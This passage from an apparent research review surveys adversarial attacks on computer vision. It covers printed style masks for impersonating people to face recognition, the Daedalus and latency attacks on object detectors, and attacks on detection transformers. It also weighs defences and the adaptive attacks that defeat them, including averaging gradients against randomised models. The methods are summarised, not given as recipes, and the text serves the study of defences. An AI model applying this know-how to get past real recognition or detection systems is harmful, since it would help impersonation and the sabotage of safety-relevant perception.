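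They also report better stealth, with an average SSIM of 0.92 across the 50 targets, compared with 0.67 for AdvMask. This score compares the adversarial mask with the harmless mask in the same style, so a high value means that the attack barely changes the design. It doesn't measure how noticeable the design is in a crowd.

The masks succeeded less often when transferred to other models. In tests with one target, average success rates ranged from 43% to 88% across models with different backbones, and from 52% to 77% across models with different training losses. AdvMask did better in only one of the ten comparisons. All these models were trained on the same face dataset, so transfer to an independently built system could be worse.

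For the physical test, ten volunteers wore masks printed on paper while the researchers filmed them from the front and both sides. The target was again a white-box model.

| What the volunteers wore | Frames that matched the target |
|---|---|
| No mask | 1% |
| Surgical mask | 3% |
| Ordinary decorative masks | 7.25% |
| AdvMask | 76.75% |
| Style mask | 85.25% |

Printing and filming usually weaken an attack, but here the loss seems small, since the average for the four digital targets was 90%. However, the 400 frames for each adversarial method come from only ten people, and frames of the same person in the same mask are not independent. The nine-point lead over AdvMask is therefore less certain than it would be with 400 independent frames.

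Gong and colleagues also submitted digitally altered faces to commercial services from Baidu, iFLYTEK and Tencent. The average similarity score rose from 9 to 34 on Baidu, from 49 to 86 on iFLYTEK and from 11 to 38 on Tencent. AdvMask scored slightly lower on Baidu and Tencent and slightly higher on iFLYTEK. The paper does not give the services' thresholds for accepting a match, so these scores do not show how many impersonations would have worked. Gong and colleagues did not test the printed masks on these services.

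In *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) class the style mask as a white-box attack. They consider masks better suited to dodging than to impersonation, because a mask hides the nose and mouth and leaves less room to imitate someone else's features. The test with a printed mask shows that impersonation is possible when the attacker knows the model, but not how well it would work without that knowledge.

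### Access, visibility and reuse

The mask needs the least access at the moment of attack, because its wearer only has to stand in front of a camera. The malicious decoder has to run inside the victim's software. Both also need a model to train against and become less reliable when that model is not the real target. The semantic attack avoids this problem by testing its changes on the target itself, but the many trial images could attract attention.

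The decoder's blur would be noticeable next to the original, though a user who sees only the output might blame the camera. A changed smile is visible but unremarkable if it looks real. The mask is easy to see, but that may matter little at an unattended gate. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) concludes that visible attacks that are easy to carry out are a greater threat to commercial systems than imperceptible attacks are. The paper introduces a physical attack that succeeded 88% of the time against a black-box system. Unlike the system in the printed-mask test, this one included an anti-spoofing check, which tries to reject fake faces.

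The decoder is the easiest to reuse, since it handles any new image of the kind it was trained on. The mask works for many wearers, succeeding against the same model on at least 99.9% of faces from three other collections. But a new target needs a new generator, which took about three hours to train on one graphics card. According to *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), newer physical attacks on face recognition transfer better but often need special equipment, fabrication or a separate optimisation for each identity.

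Semantic changes carry over least well to other images. A change that Shuo Wang and colleagues found on one digit typically fooled the classifier on only 10% to 20% of other images of the same digit, and about 30% at best. At those rates, most new images would still need their own search, although the researchers call the attack highly efficient and consider a timing comparison unnecessary because an attacker can reuse the same change on any number of images.

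## Defences, and how the attacks fare on newer detectors

Derui Wang's team also tested two defences against Daedalus, one that filters the detector's boxes and one that cleans the image before detection. They judged both ineffective, although the second recovered more than "ineffective" implies.

### Filtering boxes and cleaning images

Daedalus shrinks boxes, so an obvious defence is to discard small ones. Wang and colleagues compared the sizes of the boxes that YOLO-v3 produced on 100 images before and after the attack, and set a minimum size of $10^{3.62}$, or about 4,170. If this is an area in pixels, it equals a square of about 65 by 65. They tried the filter on ten Daedalus examples, and it barely changed the false positive rate or the mAP.

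The mAP was unlikely to recover, because deleting a shrunken box does not bring back the original. The high false positive rate is more surprising, because the filter should remove many tiny false boxes. Larger false boxes may have survived, but if the test used the formula that adds 1 to both counts, an image with no boxes left would also score 100%. A count of the remaining boxes would distinguish these explanations, but the paper gives only the two scores. The filter would also discard real objects that look small, such as distant pedestrians, and an attacker who knew the threshold could aim for boxes just above it.

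The other defence, MagNet, uses an autoencoder trained to remove noise. It rebuilds each image to try to erase the perturbation, and a large difference between the input image and the rebuilt one can serve as a warning. With MagNet, the false positive rate stayed above 60% and mAP below 45% at an IoU threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.75, the false positive rate stayed above 70% and mAP below 30%. Wang and colleagues concluded that rebuilding the images "can barely increase the performance" of the detector.

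Without a defence, however, at least 90% of the boxes were false and mAP was 0 at most settings of $\gamma$, compared with an mAP of 45–59% on clean images. The MagNet figures are limits rather than averages, so they do not show the typical improvement. But a best-case mAP near 45% would be a substantial recovery, and a false positive rate of 60% means three false boxes for every two correct ones, instead of at least nine for every one.

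MagNet still left the detector unreliable. Objects in the rebuilt images did not keep their proper positions and categories, and performance fell again once $\gamma$ passed 0.7. The reconstruction error rose only after $\gamma$ reached 0.5, so it was little help in detecting weaker attacks that already do serious damage. Wang and colleagues do not report optimising Daedalus against MagNet, which might have made the attack more effective.

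### Attacks that slow the detector down

Other researchers used the large number of boxes to build a latency attack, which slows a model down and may also make its output wrong. NMS compares boxes in pairs, so its running time grows quickly with the number of boxes.

Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, made a single perturbation that an attacker can add to every frame of a video. Like Daedalus, it raises the confidence of unwanted boxes and shrinks them. It can also preserve the detection of the original objects, which makes the attack less obvious. They contrast their attack with Daedalus, which they say needs a new perturbation for each image and aims to make the output wrong. However, the seven-author version of the Daedalus paper includes a reusable printed poster, optimised over a filmed scene. The largest poster worked indoors from 0.2 to 1.8 metres away.

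In the video test, the Phantom Sponges perturbation slowed YOLOv5 from about 40 frames a second to about 16, and NMS time rose from 3 to 40.5 milliseconds per frame. In a separate test on still images, the same settings preserved only 18% of the original objects. A gentler version preserved 77%, which concealed the attack better, but it caused a smaller slowdown, increasing processing time by 45%.

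The attack also transferred poorly. A perturbation made on YOLOv5 sent about 19,200 boxes into NMS on that detector, but no more than 10 on YOLOv3 or YOLOv4. A single perturbation trained on all three detectors worked on each of them, but this does not show that it would work on a fourth.

In 2024, Chen, Chen and colleagues, in *Overload*, examined what causes the delay. They approximate the running time of NMS as

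$$T = s\left(|C|^2 + |B|\,|C|\right)$$

where $|C|$ is the number of boxes entering NMS, $|B|$ is the number that survive, and $s$ depends on the hardware and the boxes. If the same 20,000 boxes enter, the time at most doubles between almost none surviving and all surviving. Doubling both the number that enter and the number that survive quadruples it.

The number of surviving boxes had an even smaller measured effect on processing time. On a Jetson NX, a small computer for running models on devices, the median image took 200 milliseconds when 550 boxes survived and 245 milliseconds when all of the roughly 24,400 boxes did. Shrinking the boxes, which is essential to Daedalus, therefore adds little delay. Overload mainly raises confidence, and it increased YOLOv5's median processing time from 16.4 to 217.8 milliseconds.

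Chen and colleagues report that Daedalus produced about 1,500 boxes and Overload about 20,000. Ten Daedalus examples took about 145 minutes to make, while Overload processed 16 images in about three minutes. They warn that the comparison "should not be over-interpreted", because the attacks have different goals and perturbation limits.

Chen and colleagues say Daedalus is computationally demanding because it calculates the overlap between pairs of boxes, but Derui Wang's team chose the size loss partly to avoid that calculation. In the team's test on YOLO-v3, an average of 2,865 boxes per image survived NMS, so more than 1,500 must have entered it. The 1,500 figure may reflect a different detector or different settings.

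### Training detectors to resist the flood

A simple defence against a latency attack is to limit the number of boxes or the processing time. But a low limit on boxes can discard real objects in a crowded scene, and a time limit can interrupt detection, which is what the attacker wants.

*Can't Slow Me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead used adversarial training, in which a model learns to resist adversarial examples by training on them. Tianyi Wang led this work at Zhejiang University, separately from Nepal's group. The team found that false objects appear more easily in the background than on real objects, so they concentrated the training perturbations in the background. They trained with the part of YOLO's loss that teaches it to tell objects from background, until the number of boxes fell below what the hardware could process in time.

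They tested small versions of three YOLO generations against Daedalus itself. The table gives mAP on COCO at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Ordinary training, clean images | Ordinary training, Daedalus | Defensive training, clean images | Defensive training, Daedalus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 36.5 | 0.2 | 25.8 | 19.3 |
| YOLOv5 | 51.3 | 15.1 | 43.6 | 33.4 |
| YOLOv8 | 57.7 | 16.1 | 45.7 | 43.6 |

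Daedalus still greatly reduced the newer detectors' accuracy, though not as completely as YOLOv3's. YOLOv8 does not use anchor boxes, so the weakness does not depend on them. The training restored much of the lost accuracy but lowered scores on clean COCO images by 8 to 12 points. On driving photographs, it raised YOLOv8's score under Daedalus from 2.6 to 33.2 and lowered its score on clean images from 53.4 to 39.3.

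The defence also restored speed under latency attack, from 13 to 43 frames a second on a Jetson Orin NX. Tianyi Wang and colleagues tested Daedalus, Phantom Sponges and Overload, all of which predate the defence, so the results do not show how well it would resist an attack designed to defeat it.

### Detectors without non-maximum suppression

Some detectors have no NMS to attack. DETR, a detection transformer from 2020, is trained to match each real object with one prediction, so it learns to avoid duplicates. CenterNet, from 2019, looks for the centre points of objects. YOLOv10, from 2024, brought NMS-free detection to the YOLO family. But YOLOv8 still normally uses NMS, and DETA, a detection transformer, deliberately brings it back.

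DETR does not use non-maximum suppression (NMS), the filter that Daedalus evades by creating small boxes. The original DETR also makes only 100 predictions per image, compared with YOLO-v3's 10,647, so it cannot produce thousands of false boxes. Shrinking a correct box would still make it wrong, but it would no longer help the attack get extra boxes past a filter. A latency attack that works by slowing down NMS would also fail on DETR, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Overload does not apply directly to DETR or CenterNet.

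Other attacks still work. In *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (2025), Yahn, Tekin and colleagues attacked twelve detection transformers with full access to the models. Their method learns which parts of an image are most vulnerable and concentrates the perturbation there, changing no pixel value by more than about 3% of the full range. The general version of the attack cut DETR's mAP from 42.1 to 4.1 in ten steps. Across the twelve models and three versions of the attack, mAP fell by factors of 2.5 to 37.8.

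One version aims to create false boxes by treating the detector's low-confidence guesses as real objects and raising their scores. This reduced mAP from 42.1 to 9.8 on DETR, and from 51.4 to 1.4 on a related model, AlignDETR. Yahn and colleagues don't report the number of false boxes, so the attack can't be compared with Daedalus on that measure.

Attacks without access to the target model were much weaker in the comparison. Five earlier attacks, crafted on other models, reduced a Swin detector's mAP from 56.8 on clean images to between 42 and 51, even though their perturbation limit was twice as large. Removing NMS therefore blocks the method Daedalus uses, but a white-box attacker can still make the detector fail.

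### Paired labels and a suspicious-input detector

Nepal's group also developed defences for image classifiers. In *Defending against Adversarial Attack towards Deep Neural Networks via Collaborative Multi-task Training* (2018), Wang, Li and colleagues trained a classifier to give two answers that should match one of the label pairs in a table.

They made the table by attacking the training images with FGSM and recording which wrong labels the classifier gave most often. They then paired each category with the one it was least likely to be mistaken for. For example, if attacked 7s often became 9s but almost never became 6s, the partner of 7 might be 6. For a clean 7, the main output should then be "7" and the second output "6". If an attack changes the main output to "9" without changing the second to the partner of 9, the system rejects the image.

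The training loss combines three goals:

$$0.4\,J(x,y) + 0.4\,J(x_{\text{adv}},y) + 0.2\,J'(x,x_{\text{adv}},y')$$

Here $x$ is a clean image, $x_{\text{adv}}$ its adversarial version, $y$ the correct label and $y'$ the partner label of $y$. The first two terms train the main output to label both images correctly. The third trains the second output to give the partner label on the clean image and avoid it on the adversarial one.

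Wang and colleagues first measured how often the main output was correct, without using the detector to reject images. They made the adversarial examples on a substitute model and transferred them to the target. They used 10,000 examples for FGSM and 1,000 for each of the other attacks in the paper's dataset table.

| Attack | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, defended | CIFAR10, undefended | CIFAR10, defended |
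|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 34.3% | 96.2% | 61.6% | 68.6% |
| Repeated gradient steps | 35.4% | 95.8% | 50.2% | 62.5% |
| DeepFool, which seeks the smallest change | 34.1% | 96.3% | 63.8% | 71.3% |
| JSMA, which changes the most influential pixels | 40.8% | 91.3% | 11.7% | 52.7% |
| Carlini and Wagner, high confidence | 12.6% | 12.6% | 8.9% | 10.0% |

The training helped greatly on digits and less on photographs, but did almost nothing against Carlini and Wagner's high-confidence attack. The defence relies on the detector for that attack. The detector caught more than 80% of the adversarial digits and more than 95% of the adversarial photographs. More than 95% of the digits and more than 75% of the photographs it flagged were adversarial.

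On 10,000 clean images from each collection, the detector wrongly rejected 0.09% of digits and 3.92% of photographs. The photograph figure is hard to reconcile with the detection test, in which 1,000 of the 2,000 images were clean. If only about 75% of the images flagged in that test were adversarial, the detector must have wrongly flagged about 300 clean images, whereas a 3.92% rate would give about 39. The defence left accuracy on clean digits unchanged at 99.4% and reduced accuracy on clean photographs from 78.6% to 76.5%.

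### The attacker who knows the defence

An attacker who knows about the label pairs can try to change both outputs to a matching pair. Wang and colleagues recognised that an attacker could defeat the basic detector this way by minimising a combined loss for the two outputs, so they added a "gradient lock". It multiplies the main output by a function of the second output, so that attempts to change one interfere with the other.

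They then ran the combined attack themselves, using Carlini and Wagner's method on 100 MNIST images at each confidence setting. When any wrong label counted as a success, the attack succeeded against the defended model on 8% of images at the lowest setting and none at the higher settings. Without the defence, it always succeeded. Attempts to produce a particular wrong label all failed against the defended model.

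This was an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence, but it was limited. The team excluded the full white-box case, which they considered nearly impossible to defend against. They also acknowledged that the defence relies on gradient masking, which "is not the best way of defence". Gradient masking makes adversarial examples harder to find by following gradients, but does not necessarily remove them. Wang and colleagues expected that JSMA could still find them if the attacker knew the model.

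*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends trying an adaptive attack against every proposed defence. The attacker should design the attack after the defence is complete and account for any later changes to the defence. A defence may stop every existing attack simply because none of them was designed to overcome it.

Testing a defence against one adaptive attack is often not enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences. Developers had run adaptive tests on almost all of these defences, yet Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen. In most cases, they reduced the model's accuracy to that of a baseline model. They used known techniques but had to adapt them to each defence, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

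None of the thirteen defences came from Nepal's group, but the techniques could provide stronger tests of collaborative training. An attacker could replace the gradient lock with a simpler function when computing gradients, or search for changes without using gradients. The original test in which the attacker knew about the defence used only Carlini and Wagner's gradient-based attack, so that attack's near-zero success rate is weak evidence that the model resists other methods.

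### Randomness inside a vision transformer

Gong, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Entangled Tokens for Adversarially Robust Vision Transformer*, combined adversarial training with randomness. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. Its self-attention modules then let each token use information from the others. The defence adds a random token to these modules, which changes their output to

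$$Y_{\text{out}} = Y + R, \qquad R = XW^Q(rW^K)^T rW^V$$

Here $Y$ is the ordinary output, $X$ contains the image tokens, $r$ is the random token, and the $W$ matrices are learned parameters. Because $R$ changes from run to run, a perturbation that works on one run may fail on the next. Training the model with random tokens reduces the accuracy it loses on clean images when they are used.

When the model is in use, the defence draws one random token and computes a second whose effect on the gradients should be as different as possible. It then chooses between the two at random. In a model with 12 blocks of 8 attention heads each, this gives $2^{96}$ possible combinations.

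Ideally, the second token would change the gradient of the whole output. To avoid a separate calculation for every image, Gong and colleagues compare only the gradients of the random parts and leave out the gradient of $Y$, which both versions share. But $Y$ still contributes to the whole gradient. Suppose the shared part of the gradient is (10, 0) and the random parts are (0, 1) and (0, −1). The random parts point in opposite directions, but the whole gradients, (10, 1) and (10, −1), have a cosine similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98. A perturbation that works with one token could then also work with the other. The random part has to be large enough to change the direction of the whole gradient without making the model less accurate on clean images.

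The $2^{96}$ combinations are also less of an obstacle than they seem, because an attacker does not need to guess the right one. Tramèr and colleagues describe a standard attack on randomised models, in which the attacker runs the model many times, averages the gradients, and looks for a perturbation that works on most runs. A convincing test of random tokens would use this method, since an attack based on a single run could fail merely because the next run is different.

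Gong and colleagues tested three families of vision transformer on datasets including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and report that their method improves robustness. Comparing it with adversarial training alone is important. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training by itself, because the attack used in training was too weak.

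The group has also worked on three other defences. Hypernetwork adversarial training uses one network to generate parameters for another, to help make the second more robust. A defence based on latent style transformations makes small changes to features such as facial expression and treats an image as suspicious if its label changes. Decamouflage looks for images that an attacker has designed to turn into a different picture when shrunk to the size a model requires.
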